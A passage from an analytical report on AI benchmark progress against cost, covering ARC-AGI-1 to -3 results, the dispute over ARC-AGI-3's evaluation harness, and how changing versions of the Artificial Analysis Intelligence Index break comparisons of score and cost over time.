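The competition allows a comparison across three years at about 20 cents per task on nearly the same hardware. The 2024 winner scored 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and the score rose to 24.03% in 2025 and 91.25% in 2026. It increased by 22 points and then 67, or by 2.5 logits and then 3.5, so progress sped up on both scales.

The starting score is only three puzzles out of 120, so the first gain is uncertain. Even so, the 2024 winner's true score would have to be below 1% for the first year's gain to equal the second's. The doubling of computing in 2025 and the switch to systems designed for ARC-AGI-2 also favoured the first year. Prize money and a much larger field probably helped in the second year. The two contests in 2026 drew 8,466 teams, compared with 1,455 for the single contest in 2025.

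The cost of a fixed score has similarly fallen faster over time for general-purpose systems. The cost per task of scoring 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 fell tenfold, from $27 in December 2024 to $2.56 in November 2025. By the end of July 2026 it had fallen at least another hundredfold, to 2 cents or less. This comparison again depends on an uncertain assumption about o3-preview's price. If the first run cost $200 a task, the first fall was 78-fold, and the two declines look much more alike.

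Cheap product lines kept improving quickly after July. DeepSeek's Flash model rose from 61.4% on ARC-AGI-2 to 72.9% in September and 78.1% in October, and Google's Flash model rose from 60.4% in late July to 89.2% in early September. ARC Prize's dated list doesn't include costs, so these models can't be placed on a fixed-budget line yet. If DeepSeek's cost stayed near 4 cents per task, the score available at that budget rose by 0.8 logits in eleven weeks, compared with 0.6 for the record score between July and November.

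For budgets of about $2 per task, the best score rose from 60.8% to 93.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in eight months, and from 8.6% to 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2 in six months. Both rates are very fast, but too few costs are available to calculate a second rate for either benchmark and measure whether the pace changed. The July 2026 figures for this budget are only lower bounds.

At the expensive end of ARC-AGI-2, the record score rose fastest in the second half of 2025. It rose 2.5 logits from June to December, another 2.3 by July 2026, when GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%, and another 0.6 by November, when GPT-6.2 scored 95.8%. Assuming the newest models cost no more than $40 a task, the pace held steady or slowed slightly until July 2026, then clearly slowed.

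The record score on ARC-AGI-1 rose 15 percentage points during 2025 and 8 points in the following six months, to 98.5%, but the second gain was larger in logits, at 1.9 against 1.1. Since June 2026, ten entries on ARC Prize's list have scored exactly 98.5%, and none has scored higher. This looks like a ceiling set by one or two puzzles, so ARC-AGI-1 can no longer measure how fast the best models are improving.

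Some of the progress at every price may be specific to these puzzles. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model's reasoning used the correct ARC colours, even though the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. ARC Prize concluded that ARC data was well represented in the model's training and was probably raising scores by an unknown amount. The commercial results also come from semi-private tasks, which ARC Prize has been sending to AI companies' servers since 2025. Chen's 91.25% comes from a fully private set and is safer from leaks, but a purpose-built system has had even more exposure to the format.

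## ARC-AGI-3: when more reasoning costs less

On the static ARC puzzles, more reasoning raises both the score and the cost. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62.2% on ARC-AGI-2 at low effort for $1.68 a task and 72.1% at high effort for $2.74, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games that ARC Prize launched in March 2026, more reasoning can raise the score and lower the cost. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played the games in September, it scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at maximum effort for $26,098. With a different harness, the same model reached 99.9% for $18,817.

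### Games scored by the number of moves

The foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes 135 games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them finished. It published 25 games as a demonstration and keeps 110 hidden, half for testing commercial models and half for its competition.

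The score compares a model's moves with those of people seeing the game for the first time:

**level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)², up to a maximum of 1.15**

The human figure is roughly the median among the people who finished that level. Only actions that change the game count as moves, so a model can think for as long as it likes without lowering its score. If people need 10 moves and the model needs 20, it gets 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. ARC Prize squares the ratio to penalise models that try everything until something works. (The paper's printed formula squares the 1.15 limit too, but *VISTA* (2026), which writes out the official scorer, applies the limit after squaring.)

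Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth a fifteenth of the game's score and the last a third. A model can't make up for unfinished levels by playing the others very efficiently, because its score for the game can't exceed the weighted share of levels it completed. To limit spending, ARC Prize stops a model that reaches five times the human number of moves on a level. This lowers the model's score little, since finishing the level at that point would have earned only 4%.

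Because the benchmark squares efficiency, steady progress can look like rapid acceleration. Suppose one model finishes every level in four times as many moves as the human baseline, its successor in twice as many, and the next in the same number. Each generation halves the number of moves, but the scores are 6%, 25% and 100%. A score of 100% is also higher than the average human tester's, which OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates at 48% from the published game logs.

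### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%. The human baseline was then the second-best of ten players, and a level score could not exceed 1. By the April version of the technical paper, ARC Prize had changed the baseline to the median and the limit to 1.15. The launch scores in that version differ slightly, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest at 0.50%, but such differences mean little when scores are this close to zero.

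The table shows the main results on the hidden games. ARC Prize's standard harness lets a model pass notes to itself from one move to the next but does not keep its private reasoning. A provider adapter keeps that reasoning and summarises the history when it gets long.

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | — |
| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | — |
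| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | — |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Opus 5 nearly quadrupled a two-week-old record. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, a result ARC Prize confirmed, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026). But Faisal reports that it scored only 70.3% in the standard harness, where Fable 5.2 leads. ARC Prize's list of results gives one score per model and does not name the harness. Fable 5.2's 97.7% is presumably an adapter score, since its standard score is lower, but Claude Sonnet 5.5's 72.4% from late September could be either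 an adapter score or a standard one.

With the standard harness, the record rose by 32 points in the 40 days after Opus 5, then by 18 points in the next 68. The second gain was also smaller in logits (0.9 versus 1.4), although the logit scale suits this test less well because the score isn't a share of right answers. The record rose fastest in July, before any adapter result appeared.

### Why the higher setting cost less

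ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and the total cost of running Astra on the 55 semi-private games:

| Reasoning effort | Score, standard | Score, adapter | Cost, standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

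In the standard harness, Astra's maximum effort setting dominates the other three, scoring highest and costing least, at about $475 a game compared with $874 for medium. On a chart, the line connecting Astra's effort settings climbs to the left, rather than to the right as it normally would for a model.

ARC Prize attributes the lower bill to Astra finishing games in fewer moves at higher reasoning effort, which means fewer calls to the model and fewer tokens overall. The bill is the number of moves multiplied by the average cost of a move. Higher effort raises the cost of a move, but the total still falls if the number of moves falls by a larger factor. Going from medium to maximum effort cut Astra's bill by 46%. That implies 46% fewer moves if a move cost the same at both settings, or 73% fewer if a move cost twice as much at maximum effort.

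Moves are expensive even when the model reasons very little, because each call includes the history of the game. Each picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, and OpenAI's tokenizer turns each cell into about one token. In July, the official harness kept up to 175,000 characters of history, enough for about 42 pictures. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, rereading that much history would cost $1.75 a move before any discount for cached text. A few thousand extra tokens of reasoning are worthwhile if they save even one such move.

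The rule that stops a model at five times the human number of moves also affects the bill. Take a game with five levels, each of which takes people 20 moves:

| How the model plays | Moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Never solves the first level | 100 | 0% |
| Solves every level with four times the human moves | 400 | 6% |
| Matches people on every level | 100 | 100% |

The mediocre player makes four times as many moves as either of the others. Cost should therefore rise with ability at first, as a model gets further into each game, and fall once the model starts to play efficiently. This is probably part of why Opus 4.8's run cost only about $10,000 for a score of 1.5%. It also means the reversal may not hold for weak models, whose costs will rise if more thinking takes them from the first level to the third.

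With the adapter, all four settings scored between 98.4% and 99.9%, and the most expensive cost only 11% more than the cheapest. Maximum effort still dominates the extra-high and medium settings. High effort stays on the frontier because it scored 1.3 points more than maximum for about $1,500 extra. However, each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, so a repeat run could easily reverse the order.

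### The dispute over the harness

ARC Prize chose a plain harness because it wanted to measure the model without help from software that people had written for these games. Every model got the same short instructions and no tools, though a provider might use its own behind the scenes. Before launch, the foundation had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another game. The foundation concluded that hand-made strategies don't carry over to new games, and that a general intelligence shouldn't need them. It also expected the most general ideas from harness research to end up inside commercial models, as step-by-step reasoning already had.

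OpenAI objected on 29 July, five days after Opus 5 took the record. Its staff had been puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve long-standing open problems in mathematics and still score 7.8%. They read through some of its games and found two problems with the harness:

- It discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.
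- Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness dropped the oldest messages, and the model lost its record of early moves as well.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One retains reasoning between calls, and the other, compaction, summarises a long history instead of cutting it off. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth as many output tokens. The result comes from OpenAI and covers the easier public games, but the explanation fits what ARC Prize later measured with Astra.

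François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings available to any customer of the provider. He called the resulting difference in conditions between providers a potential parity issue, but acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported".

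This seems the right place to draw the line. The Duke experiment is good evidence against harnesses that contain strategies for particular games, but it has no bearing on whether a model should remember its own thoughts. The standard harness was also never entirely neutral. Around the time of the Opus 4.8 test, ARC Prize changed its instructions after noticing that GPT and Gemini models responded to the original wording differently from other models. Losing private reasoning also seems to hurt some companies' models more than others'. Fable 5.2 scores 16 points lower in the standard harness than with the adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 30 points lower, and Gemini 4 Argon scores 48 points lower.

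ARC Prize published both results for Astra in September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points above its maximum-effort score without the adapter. A model that retains what it has worked out apparently needs little further reasoning before each move. The adapter also saves money on games that Astra could already win. In the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast.

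OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, uses the adapter score when it says that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many reports compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made the same comparison, later pointed out that the like-for-like rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra was artificial general intelligence.

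OpenAI's ARC-AGI-3 figure also changed around the launch, from 98.6% in a draft sent to journalists to 99.99% in the published post. The draft figure matches Astra's result at maximum effort, while ARC Prize's table has 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may have switched to the best of several settings. Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found that five other published figures had changed, some for competitors' models. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the model version, the harness and the run. Variation of that size is enough to reorder models near 100%, but far too small to explain a 37-point gap between harnesses.

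### What smaller budgets buy

The best evidence of low-cost play on hidden games comes from the competition, whose winning programs run offline. According to Faisal, Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, higher than either Astra model's score in the standard harness. If its computing budget was close to the roughly $50 that entrants got in the ARC-AGI-2 contest, the run cost several hundred times less than Astra's. The comparison is loose because the competition uses the other 55 hidden games and allows software written for ARC-AGI-3. Nobody has claimed the $700,000 grand prize.

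Tufa Labs' earlier entry, which won a prize in June, gives some idea of its approach. According to ARC Prize, the entry uses a small open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, that treats each game as a programming problem. The model writes and runs Python code to examine the grid, makes a move and checks what changed. The team found that hand-made tools made the model play worse, and credited its gains to better base models and to letting the model see the board as an image.

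Results on the 25 public games look far cheaper still. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists these entries, with costs for the whole set:

| Entry | Date (2026) | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| TELL | 9 April | 43.9% | $1,406 |
| DreamTeam | 4 May | 38.1% | $18,000 |
| OpenClaw | 15 May | 5.2% | $2,912 |
| NOOA | 9 July | 85.1% | $332 |
| baseline1 | 15 July | 99.0% | $400 |
| Retrodict | 19 July | 99.9% | $654 |
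| Tycho | 29 July | 100% | $2,986 |

The price of matching TELL's 43.9% fell more than fourfold in three months. Several of the best entries have the model write a simulation of the game, check it against the recorded moves and plan inside it. Simulated moves don't count, so this is another way to use more computation and fewer real moves. baseline1 cost $400, or $16 a game, compared with more than $300 a game for Astra with its adapter.

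That difference is weak evidence of how the two would compare on the same games. Entrants can study the public games in advance, and ARC Prize does not verify these scores. It has even released a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. The public games are also easier. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on them and about 1.5% on the hidden ones. One of the competition's June prizewinners warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the competition's hidden set.

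Cheap general-purpose models have made much less progress than these specialised systems. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 in October, scored 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8%. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 35%, but ARC Prize's list gives neither its cost nor the harness. DeepSeek's score falls between the record scores for June (1.5%) and July (7.8%), which puts it three or four months behind. That is close to the lag of one quarter that *From BERT to Frontier Agents* found for budget models on other tests. It is unknown whether DeepSeek's score will now rise as fast as the record did in July.

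### Reading a frontier when the harness moves both axes

In September, ARC Prize's leaderboard page still listed a $10,000 limit on charted runs. But the chart the foundation published with Astra's results includes the model's runs in both harnesses, and every run in the cost table above cost more than $17,000. The limit evidently does not apply to ARC-AGI-3 in practice. Enforcing it would remove the most expensive part of the frontier.

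Buyers can choose the harness as well as the model. TNW notes that the adapter relies on documented features that any developer can use, so the frontier should include it. Every standard run in the table is then dominated, leaving only the adapter's maximum and high settings on the frontier. The frontier moved toward higher scores and lower costs without a new model, because switching to the adapter raised Astra's score by 36 to 60 points, depending on effort, and cut the cost by 34% to 60%.

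Scores from different dates show progress in the models themselves only if the harness stays the same. ARC Prize's listed results rise from 30.2% for Opus 5 to 99.95% for GPT-6 within six weeks. In the standard harness, the rise was from 30.2% to 62.7%, less than half as large. Even that is not a measure of the models alone, since it partly reflects how well each one performs without its earlier reasoning.

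The adapter scores would be a better guide to what customers can get, but they can't show how fast performance improved because they start in September, at 99.9%, with no earlier model to compare on the hidden games. If the two settings had tripled Sol's score on the hidden games, as they did on the public ones, Sol would have reached about 22% in July. Rerunning the July models with their own adapters would replace that guess with a measurement, and recording the costs would show whether cheaper models gained as much as Astra did from keeping their reasoning.

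## The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index against cost per task

ARC Prize measures the cost of solving puzzles and games. Artificial Analysis does the same for a broader mix of work, including programming, office tasks and science. It charts each model's score on its Intelligence Index against its average cost per task. In 2026 the cost of reaching some scores fell severalfold within weeks. But Artificial Analysis changed the tests so often that its published figures can't show whether progress accelerated at any particular cost.

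### What the index averages

George Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith founded Artificial Analysis, which runs the tests itself and has published the index since January 2024. It sometimes works with the companies it ranks. According to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 5* (2026), for example, it helped Anthropic evaluate that model before release.

The index is a weighted average, with a maximum of 100. Artificial Analysis (2026) launched version 5 on 27 October with nine tests in four categories, each worth a quarter of the total:

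| Category | Test | Weight | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase (long office projects) | 15% | 91 |
| | AutomationBench-AA (business software) | 5% | 657 |
| | GDP.pdf (long documents) | 5% | 100 |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 (changes to real projects) | 15% | 132 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command-line work) | 10% | 66 |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science (research workflows) | 15% | 70 |
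| | CritPt v2, hard subset (physics) | 10% | 40 |
| General | AA-Omniscience (facts, with credit for not guessing) | 15% | 3,000 |
| | HLE-Diamond (difficult exam questions) | 10% | 1,000 |

Tests with private questions or held-out answers make up 60% of the index's weight, which should reduce the contamination that affects GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench Verified.

Most of the tests give a percentage, but AA-Briefcase gives an Elo rating, based largely on comparisons of two models' work on the same task. According to Artificial Analysis's methodology page, the index converts this rating to a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Claude Sonnet 5.5 has the highest rating, 1812, which becomes 66% and earns 9.8 of the 15 points available. The company freezes the rating it uses for each model when it adds that model, so the ratings of two models added months apart may be based on comparisons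 with different models.

### From token prices to cost per task

The simplest cost axis is a blended token price, which combines the input and output prices at a fixed ratio, usually three input tokens to one output token. At that ratio, GPT-6 Astra's prices of $10 for input and $50 for output give a blended price of $20 per million tokens, and GPT-5.6 Sol's $4 and $20 give $8. The blended price doesn't account for how many tokens each model uses per task.

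The cost of running the whole index includes token use. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 at medium effort matched Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort on the index for about $1,200, compared with $4,800. The weakness of this measure is that it also depends on how many questions the index contains.

In June 2026 the company introduced cost per task and began counting cached tokens. Artificial Analysis first described the new figure as the total cost divided by the number of tasks. By August, Artificial Analysis was defining it as a weighted average:

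**cost per task = sum over all tests of (test's weight in the index × cost of running the test ÷ number of tasks in it)**

The weights make a large difference to the average cost per task because the tests vary so much in size. In version 5, the two general-knowledge tests contain 78% of the tasks but have 25% of the weight. The four sets of long agent tasks (AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode and the two Terminal-Bench tests) contain 7% of the tasks and have 55% of the weight. If a long agent task cost $10 and every other task cost 5 cents, the plain average would be 74 cents a task and the weighted average $5.52.

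The company also changed its cost-per-task method on 30 July. It reported that the change raised the estimates slightly and had little effect on relative positions, so the June and August costs are roughly comparable. The cached share of the bill comes from live measurements of how often each model's cache is used, not from the test run, so a model's listed cost could change without a new run.

Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 show how the choice of cost axis can change the frontier. In June, Opus 4.8 scored 56 and Sonnet 5 scored 53. Anthropic charges less per token for Sonnet models than for Opus models, so if these were the only two models on a chart of token prices, both would be on the frontier. But Sonnet 5 at maximum effort generated about 40% more tokens per task than Sonnet 4.6 and took about three times as many turns on agent tasks. At its regular price, Sonnet 5 costs more per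 task than Opus 4.8, which cost $1.78, so Opus 4.8 dominates it on a chart of cost per task. Sonnet 5 launched at a promotional price, so it could drop off the frontier when the promotion ends.

### The frontier in 2026

The table below starts in February 2026. Going back further would mean using versions 1 to 3 of the index, which had different tests, and relying mostly on token prices. Gundlach and colleagues used archived prices, but paired them with Epoch AI's benchmark scores rather than this index.

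No point dominates another in its row, but some might not be on the frontier if every model and effort setting were included. Costs in the first two rows are for the whole index, and costs in the other rows are per task.

| Date (2026) | Version | Score and cost |
|---|---|---|
| February | 4.0 | GLM-5, 50 ($384); GPT-5.2, 51 ($2,304); Claude Opus 4.6, 53 ($2,486) |
| April | 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 57 (about $900) |
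| 16 June | 4.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 44 ($0.04); GPT-5.5, 55 ($0.99); Claude Opus 4.8, 56 ($1.78); Claude Fable 5, 60 ($3.25) |
| 17 July | 4.1 | GPT-5.6 Luna, 51 ($0.21); Grok 4.5, 54 ($0.31) |
| Early August | 4.1.1 | DeepSeek V4 Flash, 50 ($0.03); Claude Opus 5, 63 (less than Fable 5) |
| 29 September | 4.3 | GPT-6.1 Sol ($0.72); GPT-6 Astra, one point higher ($3.26) |
| 27 October | 5.0 | GPT-6.1 Sol, 55 ($1.27); GPT-6 Astra, 57 ($6.24); Claude Opus 5.5, 58 ($10.04) |
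| 17 November | 5.0.1 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 57 (about $0.94); GPT-6.2 Astra, 62 (about $4) |

The February figures come from *AI Intelligence and Benchmarking Cost (Feb 2026)* (2026), an unofficial summary. It puts an asterisk next to the costs for GPT-5.2 and GLM-5, so those two are probably estimates. According to the AI researcher Raschka, a model's official page may also show an estimated score until the company finishes its own evaluation.

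In June the frontier ran from DeepSeek V4 Pro at 4 cents a task to Claude Fable 5 at $3.25, a factor of about 80. Fable 5 was unavailable at the time, and without it the factor was about 45. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reported that six companies had a model scoring above 50 in July, up from two in early June. Several of these models cost between 20 and 32 cents a task. GPT-5.6 Luna, at 21 cents, dominated Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 at 26 cents and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 at 32 cents, since all three scored 51.

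DeepSeek then released a new V4 Flash at the end of July. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows the chart, suggested that it might be the best value for its intelligence on the market. The model scored 50 at about 2.8 cents a task. Models that scored higher cost up to about $3 a task, so costs along the frontier again varied by a factor of about 100.

Prices in the upper half of the frontier also fell quickly in September. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) compared three generations of OpenAI's Sol models on the same version of the index. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $1.99 a task. GPT-6 Sol scored one point higher for $1.05, and a week later GPT-6.1 Sol scored four points above that for $0.72. Every effort setting of GPT-6.1 Sol was on the frontier.

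At the end of October, Opus 5.5 scored three points more than GPT-6.1 Sol and cost eight times as much per task. Claude Fable 5.1 was the most expensive of the ten leading models in the company's comparison, at $13.04 a task, but it was not on the frontier, because Opus 5.5 scored higher and cost less.

Three weeks later, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), OpenAI held most of the frontier, and Anthropic and Meta held the rest. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the record score. GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score of 57 at about 15% of the cost. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than its predecessor and cost about $4 a task instead of $6.24. Much of that saving came from lower token prices, since OpenAI had cut the main prices by 20% and the price of cached input by 60%.

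The low-cost end of the November frontier is less clear. Meta's Muse Ember scored 36, the same as Claude Haiku 5.5, at a third of the cost. Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* also listed two models, K2 Horizon and Command A+, at $0.00 a task. Only another free model can dominate a free one, so at least one of them would be on the frontier if the company counted $0.00 as a real price, which it evidently doesn't.

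### Why scores from different versions can't be joined

Artificial Analysis released ten numbered versions of the index in 2026. Some changed only how the index graded answers, while others replaced several tests at once. Version 4.0, in January, cut the top score from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond because models had saturated it, and added tests of office work and long documents. It added Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench-AA later that month.

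Subtracting a constant from the old scores wouldn't fix this, because new tests affect some models much more than others. The change from 4.0 to 4.1 can be measured with models that appear in both. The older scores in this table come from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a Chinese copy of the ranking:

| Model | Version 4.0, 31 May | Version 4.1, 16 June | Change |
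|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | −5 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57 | 46 | −11 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | −11 |

This was enough to change the frontier. In April, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview dominated Claude Opus 4.7 because it had the same score for less than a fifth of the cost. On version 4.1, Gemini scored at least seven points lower than Opus 4.7 and no longer dominated it, although neither model had changed.

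Version 5 widened the gaps further. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. The difference between GPT-6.1 Sol's lowest and highest effort settings doubled from 10 to 20 points. Joining the raw scores across versions would show DeepSeek's Flash model falling from 50 in August to 32 in October, despite an upgrade in between, and the record falling from 66 to 58 over roughly the same period. Both falls come from the new tests, but the cheap model's is larger, so the joined scores would wrongly show cheap models falling behind much faster than they did.

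The cost axis has the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* put that model's cost at $1.67 per task on version 4.1.1. The figure was $3.26 on version 4.3 and $6.24 on version 5. OpenAI hadn't raised its token prices, but the newer tests take more work. A chart that mixed the versions would make the model appear to become almost four times as expensive in two months.

Even a minor update can matter when score differences are small. Artificial Analysis (2026) said the new graders in version 4.1.1 slightly increased scores. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 in July and 61 in September, so an apparent two-point gain over that period may not reflect any progress. By 1 December, *AI 趋势*, the Chinese edition of Artificial Analysis' trends page, listed version 5.0.2, with Terminal-Bench 4.1 in place of 4.0.

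### The claim of a 10- to 100-fold fall

Artificial Analysis reportedly claims that the cost of reaching a given level on the index falls 10- to 100-fold in 6 to 18 months. It presumably uses the same method as for the efficiency charts in its *AI Trends*, which track cost per task and output price at a series of capability thresholds. This means finding the cheapest model that reaches each threshold at each date, then comparing the first cost with the latest.

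The claim covers rates of decline from 4.6-fold a year (10-fold in 18 months) to 10,000-fold a year (100-fold in six months). The low end is slightly slower than the 5.3-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues estimated for GPQA Diamond. Emberson and Roodman's estimate of 13-fold a year for completing tasks is well inside the range, but so is almost every other published estimate, which makes the claim hard to refute.

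Falls within a single version offer a cleaner test, because the tests stay nearly the same:

| Score | First cost | Later cost | Fall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 (version 4.0) | $2,486 | About $900 | At least 2.8-fold | About 2 months |
| 54 (version 4.1) | $0.99 | $0.31 | 3.2-fold | 1 month |
| 50 (versions 4.1 and 4.1.1) | At most $0.99 | $0.03 | Up to 35-fold | 6 weeks |
| 57 (versions 5.0 and 5.0.1) | $6.24 | About $0.94 | 6.7-fold | 3 weeks |

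The 35-fold fall is an upper limit because GPT-5.5 at a lower effort setting might have reached 50 for less than 99 cents in June.

A longer comparison has to cross versions of the index, which can be linked through GPT-6 Astra's results on both. Astra scored 61 at $1.67 a task on version 4.1.1 and 57 at $6.24 on version 5. GPT-6.2 Sol matched the 57 in November for about 94 cents, or about 25 cents when scaled to version 4.1.1 by the ratio of Astra's costs. Claude Fable 5 had reached roughly the same level in June for $3.25, so the price of that level fell about 13-fold in five months.

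This calculation assumes that the newer tests raised the cost of both OpenAI models by the same factor. That seems reasonable, since from version 4.3 to version 5 the cost rose 1.9-fold for GPT-6 Astra and 1.8-fold for GPT-6.1 Sol. The scores are less certain, because Fable 5's score of 60 came from the older graders and might have been a point or two higher on version 4.1.1.

The claim holds reasonably well for scores near the top of the index in 2026. It is weaker as a general rule because all of these comparisons begin within a few months of a model first reaching the score, when prices may fall fastest.

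The price of a given score also falls in steps. Zhu found that a model's posted price drops by only about 10% a year, so the price of a score falls mainly when a cheaper new model reaches it. Annualizing a three-week fall would therefore give an absurd rate.

### What the Progress Index repairs

Artificial Analysis launched the Progress Index together with version 5 of the Intelligence Index. The Progress Index uses item response theory, as Epoch AI's index does, to put models released years apart on one scale. Version 5 of the Intelligence Index re-scored only the newest models, which led Globaia to stop using it for its chart of progress since 2023. The Progress Index is meant to solve this problem by using old models' results on old tests, which works as long as enough models have been run on both old and new tests.

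The blogger datamager had already fitted a similar scale to the company's data, going back to early 2023. On that scale, open-weight models matched GPT-5 about five months after its release, and by mid-2026 they were closer to the record than at any earlier point in the series. On version 5, a few months later, the gap between open-weight models and the leader looks much wider. Some of the difference may be a real change, but the weight version 5 gives to long agent tasks and difficult science must also contribute. Open-weight models are especially weak on HLE-Diamond and Terminal-Bench-Science.

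The Progress Index corrects only the score axis. The trends page uses it to set the thresholds, but the cost on the chart is still the average cost of an Intelligence Index task, using that index's weights. If the tasks become longer, a model's cost on the chart rises even though a customer would pay the same as before for the same work. To make costs comparable across versions, the company would need to keep running one fixed set of tasks or adjust the older costs using models tested on both versions, as in the GPT-6 Astra calculation above.

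The main Progress Index charts also show only each model's highest-scoring effort setting. This works for tracking the record score over time, but it leaves out many of the points that matter to someone with a small budget. Opus 5.5 scored 58 at maximum effort, which cost $10.04 a task, and 35 at low effort, which cost $0.98. A frontier drawn only from maximum settings would omit any cheaper setting that was the best available at its price.

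### Which budgets gained the most

The published figures do allow rough comparisons of fixed-budget scores within versions 4.1 and 5:

| Period | Budget per task | Best score at start | Best score at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 June to early August | $0.05 | 44 | 50 | 6 |
| | $0.35 | At least 44 | At least 54 | About 10 or less |
| | $3.25 | 60 | 63 | 3 |
| 27 October to 17 November | $1.30 | 55 | 57 | 2 |
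| | $4 | At least 55 | 62 | 7 or less |

Over the summer, the best available score seems to have risen more at the smaller budgets than at the largest one. Some of the three-point gain at $3.25 may come from the new graders. In the autumn, the best score probably rose more at $4 than at $1.30, because GPT-6.2 Astra beat October's record at a cost within the $4 budget.

This is evidence that the frontier moved by different amounts at different prices, and that no one part of it always moved fastest. It doesn't show acceleration, because that requires at least two rates of improvement per row and each row has only one. That rate was measured over three to seven weeks, and a single launch could change it completely. The autumn figures can't supply a second rate for the summer budgets because both the scores and the costs are on new scales.

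The price of a score of 50 comes closest to a usable series, with three dates on nearly the same tests. It fell by at most 4.7-fold from June to July, and then 7.5-fold in the following two weeks. The second fall came from a single DeepSeek release, so it is weak evidence of a sharp acceleration at the cheap end. Artificial Analysis has most of the data needed for a proper test, including the token counts from each run. With token prices for each date and the cost of a fixed set of tasks, it could track the best score at 5 cents, 50 cents and $5 over several years.

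## Coding and task-completion leaderboards that report cost

Leaderboards for coding and other agent work often keep the same tasks for a year or more, which avoids the version changes that break up the Artificial Analysis series. The longest usable record is for SWE-bench Verified, where the best scores at 5 cents, 30 cents and $2 a task all rose much faster between March and September 2026 than in the six months before. The test has flaws, so the evidence for this speed-up is good only at 5 cents a task.

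### Why an agent's bill is hard to predict

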